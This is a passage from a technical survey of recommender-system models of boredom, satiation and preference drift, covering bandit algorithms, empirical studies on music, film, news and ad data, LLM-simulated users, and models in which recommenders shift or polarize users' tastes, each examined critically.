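Songs with mixed features create the links between arms. Suppose a listener likes rock and pop equally, a pop-rock song has equal parts of both, and α = −1. Playing a rock song halves the reward from rock, lowers the reward from pop-rock by a quarter and leaves pop unchanged, which seems reasonable. But playing the pop-rock song halves all three rewards. Clerici and colleagues motivate the model by saying that a pop-rock song should tire people of rock less than a pure rock song does. Their formula has this property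 for a listener who likes only rock, whose reward from rock falls by a quarter after the pop-rock song, but not for the listener who likes both genres, whose reward from rock halves after either song.

The greedy policy can lose a fixed amount per round in this model, whether the exponent is negative or positive. The exception is when the exponent is positive and the matrix starts as the identity. The song that fits the listener's tastes best at the start is then always the best choice, because each play raises its reward further. All the songs grow by the same rule, so a weaker one cannot overtake it, and the service doesn't have to choose between a good arm now and a better arm later. But while the service is learning which song is best, each play of a wrong song loses reward in that round and misses a chance to raise the reward of the right one.

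When planning is necessary, Clerici and colleagues repeat a fixed block of m + L songs. They choose the block by counting only the rewards of its last L songs, so that whatever came before the block cannot affect the choice. The loss is at most 2m/(m + L) of the highest possible reward per round, which is 10% when m = 5 and L = 95. They give an example with a negative exponent in which the loss from a block chosen this way is half of this limit.

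The learner faces the same trade-off over block length as in the model of streaks and seasons. With the best length, the regret against the best sequence is of order √d·(m + 1)^(1/2 + max(α, 0))·T^(3/4), up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. The regret increases with the memory length m, and more steeply if rewards grow with repetition (α > 0). When m and α are unknown, another algorithm chooses among candidate values. In experiments, the method outperformed both a simpler way of learning blocks and a greedy policy that was given the listener's tastes in advance.

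### What each model can express

The four models differ in how they remember old plays, and in what the system has to know before it starts.

| Model | How an old play counts | Effect on similar items | Can rewards grow with exposure? | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebounding bandit | Fades by a fixed share each round | None | No | Only the form of the equation |
| ROGUE, linear version | Fades by a fixed share each round | None | Yes | How the state changes with play and rest |
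| *Ads that Stick* | Annoyance fades, the count does not | Has only one kind of item | Yes, through the count | The count effect, the rate of fading and the length of the period |
| Linear bandit with memory | Fully for m rounds, then not at all | Yes, through shared features | Yes, but only if α is positive for all items | The form of the equation and the songs' features |

The spacing between plays has different effects under gradual fading and under a fixed window. In the rebounding bandit with b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5, a jazz song heard one round ago lowers the next jazz reward by 2, and one heard five rounds ago lowers it by 0.125. In a linear bandit with m = 5, both plays lower it by the same amount, and a song heard six rounds ago has no effect. A fixed window makes learning easier because the service can clear all earlier influences by waiting m rounds. Gradual fading is more plausible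 for people, who are unlikely to recover from a song all at once.

Modeling a song that improves over the first few plays but becomes tiresome when repeated too often requires two opposing effects. The linear bandit cannot represent such a song, because its single exponent makes every repetition within the window act in the same direction. Only the model in *Ads that Stick* contains both effects for the same item, so exposures can help when they are spread out and hurt when they are crowded together. But it has no competing items and no method for learning its parameters from responses.

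A single rate of fading is also restrictive. In the rebounding bandit, an arm that takes many rounds to recover also takes many plays to reach its lowest reward. The model therefore can't represent someone who tires of a new song in one afternoon and stays tired of it for a month. Capturing this would require a second level that fades more slowly, and the service would then have to estimate two hidden levels from the same responses.

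The base reward b of a rebounding bandit and the vector θ of a linear bandit with a finite memory are fixed, so enough rest always restores the original response. If a month of jazz has changed what a listener likes, a rebounding bandit fitted to her responses can represent the change only as satiation that fades very slowly, with γ close to 1, and will keep predicting that her old tastes will return.

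## Recommenders that model boredom, and what the data show

Listeners, viewers and readers may not tire and recover the way they do in satiation models. Data on their behaviour do show responses that fall with repetition, and responses to new songs that rise before they fall. But satiation isn't the only possible cause of a falling response, and a model that fits past behaviour doesn't necessarily lead to better recommendations.

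### Reward as a function of recent choices

In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Warlop, Lazaric and Mary let the reward from a genre depend on how often and how recently the system has chosen it. The state is the list of the last w choices. A genre's "recency" is the sum of 1/τ over its appearances in that list, where τ is how many rounds ago the system made the choice. With w = 5, a genre chosen one round ago and three rounds ago has a recency of 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. After two rounds of other genres, those choices are three and five rounds back, and the recency is 1/3 + 1/5 = 0.53. After another three rounds of other genres, both choices have left the list and the recency is zero.

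The expected reward is a polynomial in the recency ρ, with separate coefficients for each genre:

expected reward = θ₀ + θ₁ρ + θ₂ρ² + … + θ_d ρ^d.

If every coefficient except θ₀ is zero, the model is an ordinary bandit. With a negative θ₁ and no higher-order terms, the reward falls steadily with repetition. A second-degree polynomial is enough to describe a genre that people enjoy more at first and then tire of.

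Choosing a genre puts it at the front of the list and drops the oldest entry. Because each choice leads to a known state, the system can find the best policy by value iteration. This method assigns a value to every possible list, then repeatedly recalculates each value as the highest available sum of the next reward and the value of the list that follows. The best policy rests a good genre for longer than the greedy policy does. In one two-arm example, the greedy policy plays the better arm in 66% of rounds and the best policy in 57%.

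With ten genres and w = 5, there are 100,000 lists and a million combinations of list and genre. A learner that treated each combination separately would need far more responses than any listener could give. The polynomial reduces the problem to d + 1 numbers per genre, or 60 in all when d = 5. Warlop and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCRL, estimates these numbers by regression, adds a margin for uncertainty, and plans with the resulting optimistic rewards. It replans whenever its number of samples from some genre has doubled. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound does not depend on the number of states. But the planning step still has to work through every list, and with w = 10 there would be ten billion.

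### Simulators built from ratings and clicks

Warlop and colleagues checked the shape of the curves against 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website. They ordered each person's ratings by time and averaged the ratings of a genre at each level of recency. The average fell as recency rose for comedy, action and thrillers, while for drama it rose first and then fell. Within each genre, the averages differed by less than one star.

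A straight line explained 77% of the variation for comedy but none for drama, while a fifth-degree polynomial explained between 81% and 91% for each of the four genres. These percentages are high partly because averaging removes most of the differences between people and between films, so they don't mean that recency predicts one person's next rating well.

The dates are also a problem, because MovieLens records when someone submitted a rating, not when they saw the film. A person who rates ten comedies in one evening may have watched them over ten years. If she starts with her favourites, her later ratings will be lower even if she never tired of comedy.

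The researchers then wanted to know whether planning with such curves would earn higher ratings. The usual offline method, called replay, runs a new algorithm through old logs and counts a response only when the algorithm picks the logged item. This works poorly when rewards depend on history, because the earlier choices have to match too. If the algorithm's choices and the logged choices were both random picks from ten genres, six in a row would match once in a million attempts.

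Warlop and colleagues therefore built a simulator with ten genres. They used the MovieLens data to estimate how ratings change with recency, but chose each genre's starting level themselves to create varied preferences and complex dynamics. The table gives the average simulated rating from four runs.

| Policy | After 200 rounds | After 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learns every list separately (UCRL) | 3.330 | 3.327 |
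| Learns the polynomials, then chooses greedily (LinUCB) | 3.284 | 3.430 |
| Learns the polynomials and plans (LinUCRL) | 3.486 | 3.540 |
| Greedy policy with known curves | 3.538 | 3.536 |
| Best policy with known curves | 3.551 | 3.555 |

LinUCRL beat LinUCB by 0.11 of a star after 2,000 rounds. But when the system already knew the curves describing how responses change, the best policy beat the greedy one by only about 0.02, so planning ahead added very little in this simulator.

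Planning mattered more in a second simulator, built from 15 days of advertising data from the company Criteo. The log held 350 million records of people who had seen two versions of an ad display, A and B, at different frequencies. For each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten past displays, the researchers calculated how often people clicked on A and on B next. Compared with showing only A over 2,000 simulated rounds, showing only B earned 46% more clicks, the greedy policy with known click rates 61% more, LinUCRL 67% more and the best policy 95% more.

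These gains depend on the assumption that a sequence of displays causes the click rate that follows it. In the log, different people had seen different sequences. Someone who browses all day accumulates displays quickly and may click more or less than an occasional visitor for reasons unrelated to the ads. The simulator sends a single artificial user through all 1,024 sequences, so a planner can gain simulated clicks by steering that user into a sequence that was common among eager clickers, even though seeing the same displays would not turn a real person into an eager clicker.

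### Repeat listening

Work on boredom in activity logs predates these tests. In *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, Kapoor (2014) modeled a listener as being in one of two hidden states for each item, "sensitized" (highly engaged) or bored, and inferred the state from the gaps between plays. The model is semi-Markov, so the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the listener has been in it. Kapoor reported that it predicted when people would return to an item better than existing methods did, and that it improved recommendations by leaving out items a person was bored with and bringing them back later. The model's weak point is that a long gap may reflect a holiday or a seasonal song, such as Christmas music, rather than boredom.

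In the two-state model, interest in a familiar item falls and recovers, but interest in new songs seems to behave differently. In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) followed songs released on the music service Deezer in August 2022 until the end of that year. They counted a song as listened to if the person played more than 80% of it, and grouped listener-song pairs by total number of exposures. The analysis covered about 52,000 listeners and 13,700 songs.

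In every group, people listened to about 62% of first exposures. That share fell from the start among pairings with 5 to 16 total exposures. In the groups with 17 to 27, 28 to 38 and 39 to 50 exposures, it rose to a peak and then declined, and the peak was higher in groups with more exposures. In these three groups, the time between plays stayed fairly stable, then slowly lengthened.

*Discovery Dynamics* (2022), an earlier Deezer study by the same researchers, found the same rise and fall for new music. For classic rock, the probability of listening only declined. This is consistent with familiarity driving the rise, because most people already know the classics. But friends, charts and promotion could also raise interest in a new song for a few weeks, and they have less effect on older songs.

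Grouping listeners by total exposures keeps departures from distorting the first 39 points of the highest group's curve, because everyone in that group reached at least 39 exposures. But it also sorts people by when they stopped. People tend to stop when their interest is low, whatever lowered it, so some decline near the end of each curve is almost guaranteed. Likewise, people who play a song 40 times are mostly those who came to like it. The curves therefore show that liking grew in some listeners, but not that it would have grown in the others if the service had kept playing them the song.

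The *Ex2Vec* model represents each listener and each song as a point in space, and the distance between them measures how unfamiliar the song is to the listener. Each play shortens the distance, the effect of a play fades with time, and interest is highest at a middle distance. Suppose that interest is 4x − x², where x is the distance, and that a new song starts at x = 3. Interest starts at 3, rises to 4 when plays have reduced x to 2, then falls to 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. During a long break, x climbs back to 3 and interest goes through the same values in reverse. An overplayed song is therefore most interesting after a moderate break, and after a very long one it is as interesting as it was on first hearing. In a rebounding bandit, by contrast, more rest never lowers the expected reward.

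Sguerra and colleagues tested whether the model could predict, at each exposure, if a person would listen to songs withheld from that listener's training data. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for songs played and songs skipped, was 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule that people will do what they did last time scored 59.9%, and three other methods scored about 58%. The four-point gain is progress in prediction, but nobody received a playlist from the model, so the test did not measure whether people would enjoy its playlists more.

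### Telling satiation from its imitations

A curve of response against exposure can mislead, even with millions of records, for several reasons. One, which Leqi and colleagues point out, is that the current recommender influences behaviour logs. The table lists the main reasons and comparisons that would deal with them.

| Other cause | Effect on the curve | A comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
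| The content ages | Later showings do worse because the item is old | First and repeated showings of the same item on the same day |
| The context changes | Responses shift with season, hour or mood | Groups with different exposure, observed over the same period |
| People choose their own repetition | The most exposed people are those who like the item most | Random assignment of the number of showings |
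| Bored people leave | The remaining people respond better than the original group would | Outcomes for everyone assigned, including those who left |
| Tastes change | Responses fall and do not return | Rests of random length, followed by a new showing |

Music can seem to grow on people even when nobody's liking changes, because the listeners who like it less stop playing it. Suppose 50 listeners always finish 80% of a band's songs and another 50 always finish 40%, and the second group stops listening after five songs. The average completion rate is 60% for the first five songs and 80% from the sixth on.

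No single row of the table is enough. Comparing first and repeated showings of a news article on the same day removes the effect of the article's age, but the feed probably repeated the article for people who seemed likely to click. Random assignment, as in the trials of health messages, removes this bias. Explore-Estimate-Plan, the learning algorithm for rebounding bandits, also removes it, because the listener's liking doesn't determine her exposure. But it tests the arms in separate streaks, so a change in context halfway through would look like a difference between arms.

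To separate a temporary effect from a lasting one, an advertiser could show one random group 20 ads a week and another group five, then show both groups ten a week. During the first phase, the heavy group may click on a smaller share of ads because the extra ads are worse. In the second phase, both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference must come from their earlier exposure, provided the advertiser accounts for people who left. If the difference disappears within days, the heavy group was sated, but if it lasts for months, those people may have learned to ignore ads.

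An easier design to run is the holdback, in which a service launches a feature for everyone except a small random group. This measures the feature's overall effect on people but doesn't show which mechanism causes it.

### Ageing content in a live feed

*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a holdback of this kind for Google Discover, a personalized feed of web content with hundreds of millions of daily users. The feature held back is a pair of filters that remove stale items before the feed ranks the rest.

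The first filter flags articles that newer ones have made stale. For example, a report that a baseball player is weighing offers is stale once he signs with a team. The researchers had a large language model label 1.1 million pairs of articles and trained a smaller model on the labels. On 550 pairs rated by people, 83.5% of the articles the smaller model flagged were stale, and it caught 95% of the stale ones.

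The second filter removes items that expire on their own, such as a guide to tonight's meteor shower. A model uses an item's text, images and video to predict what share of its 30-day search clicks will arrive within 12 hours, one day, three days and so on, up to two weeks. The filter drops the item once the predicted share for its current age reaches 90%.

Both filters deal with restless decline and don't account for the individual user, so they treat an article the same way for someone who has never seen it and someone who has scrolled past it five times.

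In live comparisons, human raters reviewed samples of the items that gained or lost views when the filters were on. They judged about 4.3% of the items that gained views to be stale, against 11.2% of those that lost views. With an alternative based on age limits and drops in engagement, the two rates were nearly equal, at 4.0% and 4.1%. Bai and colleagues tuned all of these versions to leave engagement unchanged, because a filter can always remove more stale items by removing more of everything.

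The holdback lasted two months and compared people who had both filters with people who had neither:

| Outcome | Change with the filters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people dismissed items | −0.16% | −0.23% to −0.09% |
| Diversity of the feed | +0.13% | +0.09% to +0.17% |
| Positive engagement | +0.26% | +0.08% to +0.44% |

All three changes are in the direction the company wanted, but very small. If they are relative changes, as is usual in such tests, people with the filters dismissed about 998 items for every 1,000 dismissed by people without them.

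Complaints changed much more than engagement, with user reports of stale content falling by 54.9% over two years. This figure is relative to the period before the launch, without a control group, and Google also upgraded the models and extended the filters to new regions during those two years. The filters probably still caused much of the drop, because the user base was stable and reports of overtaken items and expired items each fell mainly in response to the filter designed for them. A feed can reduce complaints by removing many items that irritate a few people without noticeably changing the average click rate.

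Some of the decline in a feed's click rates comes from content ageing, which a rotting bandit fitted to those clicks would wrongly attribute to repeated showing. The second filter's predictions could help correct for this because they come from search clicks rather than the feed's own choices. Bai and colleagues also note that a substantial fraction of the remaining complaints concerned content the person had already seen, in the feed or elsewhere. The filters cannot help with these complaints because they keep no record of what each person has seen.

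### Learning how long to wait

Repetition is harder to avoid when a recommender has few items to suggest. ElliQ, a commercial robot for older people who live at home, can suggest about 150 activities, from games and conversations to health check-ins, and some of them are supposed to recur. A session ends the first time the person refuses a suggestion.

*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) describes a trial with 34 of the robot's users. The company already limited how soon and how often the robot could repeat each activity, with the same limits for every user. The researchers added a bandit algorithm that learned from each acceptance or refusal and could choose only among the activities the limits allowed. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% under the company's existing rules. The researchers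 report that the improvement was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003).

Zvi and Kaminka conclude that boredom is a key factor in keeping people's acceptance high. The trial is weak evidence for this, because the existing rules seem to have operated under the same limits. If so, the difference of about four points comes from what the bandit learned about people's preferences, and the limits' contribution is unknown. Measuring it would require turning off the limits for a random half of the robot's users. The account of the trial also has no mention of random assignment, so the rise over eight weeks could be partly due to people getting used to the robot.

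The paper's main proposal is to learn the limits for each person and activity. In its model, a person always refuses an activity if too few sessions have passed since the robot last suggested it. Once enough sessions have passed, she accepts it with a fixed probability. The algorithm first searches for this threshold by suggesting the activity after a certain number of sessions, counting how often she accepts, and then trying shorter or longer waits depending on the result. Once it knows the threshold, it estimates how much she likes the activity. This avoids planning over whole histories, which LinUCRL requires and Zvi and Kaminka consider impractical for large catalogues.

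The search can be slow because the robot has to wait out each gap it tests. Suppose the threshold is at most 16 sessions, and the robot tries gaps of 8, 12, 14 and 15 sessions, five times each. That takes 5 × 49 = 245 sessions, or about four months at two sessions a day, and her tolerance may well have changed by then. The robot can test other activities in the meantime.

In simulations based on 117 user profiles, the algorithms that learned thresholds produced longer sessions than standard bandit algorithms. Standard algorithms ignore spacing, so they are bound to do poorly with users who refuse anything repeated too soon. The comparison shows that the search can find thresholds when they exist. A trial with the learned limits is needed to test whether people have sharp thresholds and whether those remain stable long enough to be useful.

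### Can there be too much novelty?

A system that avoids repetition may show people more unfamiliar content, and they may tire of that too. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define "exploration saturation" as the point where more novelty or diversity no longer makes recommendations more useful to a person. "Exploration" here means showing people unfamiliar content, which differs from its meaning in bandit problems.

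Ayiku and colleagues used a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people and 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Four standard recommenders produced lists for each person at successive points in their history. The researchers measured how evenly each list was spread across categories, sorted the lists by this measure, and checked how often a list contained the next item the person chose.

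On the Last.fm data, this hit rate fell steadily as diversity increased for one recommender, rose and then levelled off for another, fluctuated for a third, and stayed near zero for the fourth. The curves were flatter on the MovieLens data. People with short histories appeared to reach saturation earlier, and the researchers infer that giving everyone the same amount of novelty may disadvantage these people.

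The study shows how accurately a recommender predicts the next item when its list is more or less diverse. It can't show how people respond to novelty, because the recommenders produced the lists years later from old records and none of these people saw them. Accuracy and diversity may be related for reasons other than fatigue. For example, someone with wide-ranging tastes may get diverse lists and also be hard to predict.

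The result for short histories may come from how the study locates the saturation point, which is the first step up in diversity where a person's hit rate fails to rise. Suppose a person's true hit rate is 10% at low diversity and 20% at medium diversity. With 100 lists at each level, there is only about a 3% chance that the observed rate fails to rise. With two lists at each level, the chance is 70%, mostly from cases where neither level records a hit. People with short histories would therefore seem to saturate early even if they enjoyed novelty as much as everyone else.

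Ayiku and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are indirect and propose live studies as future work. A suitable study would give people randomly chosen amounts of unfamiliar music for several weeks and record what they finish, what they say about it and whether they come back. Tolerance for novelty may well have a limit that varies between people, but these data can't show where it is.

### What simulated users can show

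The gains that Warlop and colleagues report for LinUCRL, and that Zvi and Kaminka report for learned thresholds, come entirely from tests on simulated users. Such tests are inexpensive and don't disturb real users, and language models now make the simulated users more lifelike. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built artificial users that look at film posters, read descriptions, click, rate and leave. They propose testing on these artificial users as an alternative to live tests.

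Each artificial user has a fatigue budget and leaves when it runs out. A formula sets how much of the budget each action uses, and an action uses less when the user finds the page more interesting. Suppose the budget is 20 units, and an action uses 0.5 units at the highest level of interest and 2 units at the lowest. A user who stays until the budget runs out takes 40 actions with a very good recommender and 10 with a very poor one. A study with these users would find that better recommendations delay fatigue, but only because the formula assumes it.

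The results also depend on the language model used to simulate the users. When the system recommended films at random, users based on GPT-4o clicked on 23% of them, compared with 9% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three versions ranked five recommenders in the same order, so they may be useful for choosing between algorithms that differ a lot in accuracy. But the fatigue system does not model satiation from repeated exposure, because the fatigue budget resets each session and depends on actions and interest, not on how often the user has seen a film or genre. A recommender that spaced its films over several weeks to let interest recover would therefore gain nothing from this system.

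## Models in which exposure changes tastes

Satiation models keep the base reward fixed, whereas models of changing tastes allow it to change. A system that plans ahead may then earn more reward by changing a person's tastes than by catering to her current ones.

### A taste worth cultivating

Suppose a video service offers two kinds of video, A and B, to a viewer whose taste for A is a number x between 0 and 1. Showing A earns 10x and showing B earns 6(1 − x). Each showing of A raises x by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, and each showing of B lowers it by 0.1, down to a minimum of 0. The viewer starts at x = 0.3.

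| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the round, A only | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total so far, A only | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| Reward in the round, B only | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total so far, B only | 4.2 | 9 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 38.4 |

Showing only B earns more in total through round five, after which showing only A does. A service that maximizes total reward over a long horizon therefore starts with A, even though she likes those videos less at first. After seven showings her taste for A reaches 1, and A earns 10 in every later round.

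A myopic service, which counts only the immediate response, shows B first because 4.2 is more than 3. This makes B more attractive in the next round, so the service keeps showing it, and after three showings her taste for A is gone. The myopic service has changed her taste too, but it had no incentive to do so. If her taste stayed at 0.3 whatever she watched, the myopic service would still choose B, but the long-horizon service would switch from A to B. The long-horizon service therefore chose A only because showing A changes her taste.

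The myopic service also magnifies small differences in taste. For a viewer who starts at x = 0.4, A earns 4 and B earns 3.6, so the service shows her A and her taste climbs to 1. The two viewers began 0.1 apart and end up at opposite extremes.

Accepting low rewards early can also increase the total reward in a rising bandit, but showing one arm there doesn't reduce the value of the others. In this model, each showing of A makes B worth less to the viewer. A viewer at x = 1 gets nothing from B, and the service's total reward doesn't include that loss because the service no longer shows B.

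### Drift towards whatever people see

Tastes usually have more than one dimension. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe a person's tastes by a vector π and each item by a vector v. As in a linear bandit, the rating is their inner product plus noise. Their model of the mere-exposure effect is

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ(v(t) − π(t)),

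where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance to the item that her tastes cover with each showing.

Suppose a listener's tastes are 0.2 for jazz and 0.8 for folk, a jazz song has the vector (1, 0), and γ is 0.1. One jazz song moves her tastes to 0.28 for jazz and 0.72 for folk, and ten in a row move them to 0.72 and 0.28. This drift doesn't depend on her opinion of the songs, so a listener who disliked jazz would move towards it in the same way.

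Much of the research on mere exposure uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. Curmei and colleagues therefore look for experiments closer to recommendation. In one, people repeatedly saw images of invented but plausible products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the attractiveness rating of the proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points. These results support the direction of the drift, but they don't establish the formula or show that a taste acquired this way lasts for months.

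The long-run effect of the rule depends on how the system chooses items. In simulations, a system that always showed the same item drew the person's tastes all the way to that item, and so did a greedy system. When the system chose at random, the pulls largely cancelled and her tastes stayed around zero. A softmax recommender, which favours items with high predicted ratings but sometimes picks others, kept her tastes moving through the space of items for as long as it ran.

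Curmei and colleagues then built a recommender that exploits this drift. It recommends only items in the direction a user's tastes have just moved, which pushes them further the same way. Softmax gives the best possible trade-off between high ratings and variety when tastes are fixed, but the new recommender beat it on both measures when tastes drifted. A company that judged its recommenders by average rating and diversity would therefore prefer the one designed to push users' tastes further.

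### Surprise and the return to a baseline

A second rule from Curmei and colleagues makes the direction of drift depend on whether an item was better than expected:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ|s|(±v(t) − π(t)).

The sign is plus after a pleasant surprise and minus after a disappointment. To calculate the surprise s, the model subtracts a weighted average of past ratings from the rating, then passes the difference through an arctangent function to limit the effect of extreme values. The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would contradict the paper's explanation and results.

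Disappointments change a user's taste more than pleasant surprises do. Suppose there is a single dimension, her taste is 0.5, the item is at 1, and γ is 0.1. If the item beats her expectations by 0.2, her taste moves toward 1, rising by about 0.01. If it falls short by 0.2, her taste moves toward −1, falling by about 0.03, because −1 is three times as far from 0.5 as 1 is.

With a greedy recommender, this rule produces cycles. The first good item raises her taste for similar items, so the recommender repeats them and her ratings keep exceeding her expectations. Eventually her expectations catch up, and a slightly worse rating then starts a decline. Because her expectations fall more slowly than her ratings, she is disappointed repeatedly until she has almost no taste left. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, another item can surprise her and the cycle restarts. Curmei and colleagues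 know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, so the cycles may be a flaw in the formula.

They call this rule "operant conditioning", the term that Darmasubramanian and colleagues use for annoyance with repeated ads. The advertising paper also cites Curmei and colleagues for a real-world δ of 0.98, but their δ determines how quickly old ratings drop out of a person's expectations, and they tested none of their models on user data. Their work therefore doesn't measure how fast annoyance fades.

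Their third rule represents hedonic adaptation, a return to a personal baseline π̄ whatever the system shows:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ(π̄ − π(t)).

Adaptation and mere exposure together produce a taste that lasts only as long as the exposure continues. If each showing moves a listener's tastes 10% of the way to jazz, while adaptation moves them 1% of the way back to her baseline each round, constant exposure to jazz leaves her tastes ten elevenths of the way from her baseline to jazz, where the two effects balance. If the service then stops playing music to her, half the change is gone after 69 rounds. The choice between calling this slow satiation and calling it a preference shift that wears off is partly a matter of definition.

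In the cited experiments on hedonic adaptation, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale in three days, and enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. Pleasure faded during exposure in both cases, which satiation would also explain. The experiments don't show that people regain their old tastes after a service has changed them, or how strong that return is.

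### Drift that depends on liking

A song that someone hates may put her off the whole genre. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, build this into the rule

p̃(t+1) = p(t) + η(p(t)·q(t))q(t),

after which they rescale p̃ to length 1 to get the new tastes p. The item's vector q also has length 1, so only directions matter. The inner product p·q, the person's affinity for the item, is 1 if her tastes match it perfectly, 0 if she is indifferent and −1 if her tastes are directly opposed to it. The constant η sets her sensitivity. If she likes the item, her tastes move towards it. If she dislikes it, they move away.

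Suppose a listener's affinity for a song is 0.5 and η is 0.1. Each play multiplies the part of her tastes that lies along the song by 1.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, and then her tastes are rescaled. Her affinity is 0.83 after ten plays and 0.97 after twenty. Someone who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.83 and −0.97. A radio station that plays the same song to everyone would therefore split its audience into people who strongly like the song and people who strongly dislike it.

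A personalized service can choose a different song for the listeners who hate this one, so high ratings are very easy to get. Dean and Morgenstern measure regret against an affinity of 1 in every round, as if the service always had a song that fitted the listener perfectly. In the example, repeating the one song loses 0.5 in the first round and less in every later one, and the losses add up to about 4.5 however long the service runs. Repeating any song the listener likes at all keeps regret bounded. If the service doesn't know which songs she likes, it can take two songs that point in sufficiently different directions, test one, and switch to the other if her responses aren't favourable. Its regret then grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

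The low regret is weak evidence that the service has learned her tastes, since it kept recommending a mediocre match until she adapted to it. If it gives each of a thousand listeners whichever of three songs is nearest to their tastes, they end up with only three sets of tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse". It can occur without polarization, which concerns the spread of tastes across the whole population.

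They therefore propose a second goal, keeping each person's tastes close to where they began. Repeating the song nearest a listener's tastes fails because her tastes move to that song and stay there. Mixing songs can work. If two songs lie 30 degrees to either side of her tastes and the service picks each with equal probability, their sideways pulls cancel on average and her tastes stay near the middle. If each song is more than 45 degrees away, the sideways part of her tastes grows faster than the part the service wants to preserve, so the mixture no longer keeps her tastes in place.

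Preserving her tastes keeps her affinity for the songs lower than it could be. In the 30-degree example, it stays around 0.87, whereas repeating one of the songs would bring it close to 1. The guarantee requires the service to know her original tastes or infer them from her ratings, and it assumes her sensitivity shrinks over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, her tastes keep shifting a little with every song and never settle.

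### Interest that feeds on clicks

In the rule that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate, a person's interest in an item changes with her own response. Let μ be her interest, which can be any positive or negative number. She clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), and then

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ if she clicks, and μ(t) − δ if she sees the item but doesn't click.

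At μ = 0 she clicks half the time, so her interest is equally likely to rise or fall. At μ = 1 she clicks 73% of the time, and her interest rises by 0.46δ per showing on average. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Chance in the first few responses can therefore lead two people who start at zero to opposite extremes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that interest is certain to go to plus or minus infinity if the steps are bounded and high interest tends to rise, and low interest to fall, by more than some fixed amount. Under much weaker conditions, they prove only that interest will at some point exceed any given limit, though it may keep returning.

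The difference between the two theorems affects their simulations. They drew δ for each item at random from between −0.01 and 0.01 and stated that interest in every item goes to infinity. But when δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which pulls interest back towards zero, as in satiation. Only the weaker theorem covers those items, and interest in them could take far longer to reach an extreme than anyone would use the service.

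Curmei and colleagues object to models of this kind because unbounded interest in one type of content isn't plausible. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold for interests confined to a range, if "extreme" means approaching the ends of the range. In the simulated model, infinite interest means that the person clicks every time, which is still a strong prediction because few people click on everything a service shows them from their favourite category.

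The simulations compared five recommenders, each showing five items per round from a pool of 100. Interests changed fastest under the recommender that was given every δ and chose the items in which interest would grow fastest. The recommender given the person's current interests came second, followed by Thompson sampling and an algorithm based on optimism under uncertainty, with random choice slowest. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both its choices and the person's strongest interests to five items.

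Exploration usually slowed this narrowing. However, adding a little noise to the recommender that had access to her current interests made them change faster, because it then showed some items that gained interest more quickly than its original top choices. Steadily adding new items helped more, by limiting how often any one item appeared. When the pool grew in proportion to time, interests stayed bounded under both learning algorithms and under random choice, but not under the two recommenders given information the others lacked.

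A learner can produce such effects without representing its own influence, as the myopic service that shows only B does. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a linear bandit that assumes fixed tastes, while its users' tastes in fact drift towards what it recommends. Under certain conditions the bandit still learns the population's tastes correctly. But how much it explores affects what people end up liking, and an algorithm that explores less can polarize them.

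### Wanting more and enjoying it less

In the models so far, a higher response goes with stronger liking. Economic models of addiction separate the two. Past consumption builds up a stock S, also called addiction capital, which follows

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + C(t),

where C is current consumption and d is the share of the stock that fades each round. The stock lowers the person's overall level of enjoyment, which economists call tolerance. It also increases what she gains by consuming now instead of abstaining, which they call reinforcement.

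Suppose a viewer either watches a video (C = 1) or doesn't (C = 0), and her enjoyment is 4C + 2CS − 6S.

| Stock S | Enjoyment if she watches | Enjoyment if she abstains | Gain from watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 2 | −4 | −12 | 8 |

If half the stock fades each round and she watches every time, the stock approaches 2 and her enjoyment falls from 4 to −4. If she had never started, her enjoyment would have stayed at 0. Yet in any single round she enjoys watching more than abstaining, and the difference grows with the stock. If she quits at a stock of 2, her enjoyment is −12 in the first round, −6 in the second and −3 in the third, compared with −4 in every round if she continues. Quitting gives her a higher total only from the sixth round, so a viewer who looks fewer than six rounds ahead will keep watching.

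A service paid per view would record perfect results throughout and see no sign of satiation. The stock follows almost the same equation as the satiation level in a rebounding bandit, but a high stock makes a break more painful, whereas satiation encourages one.

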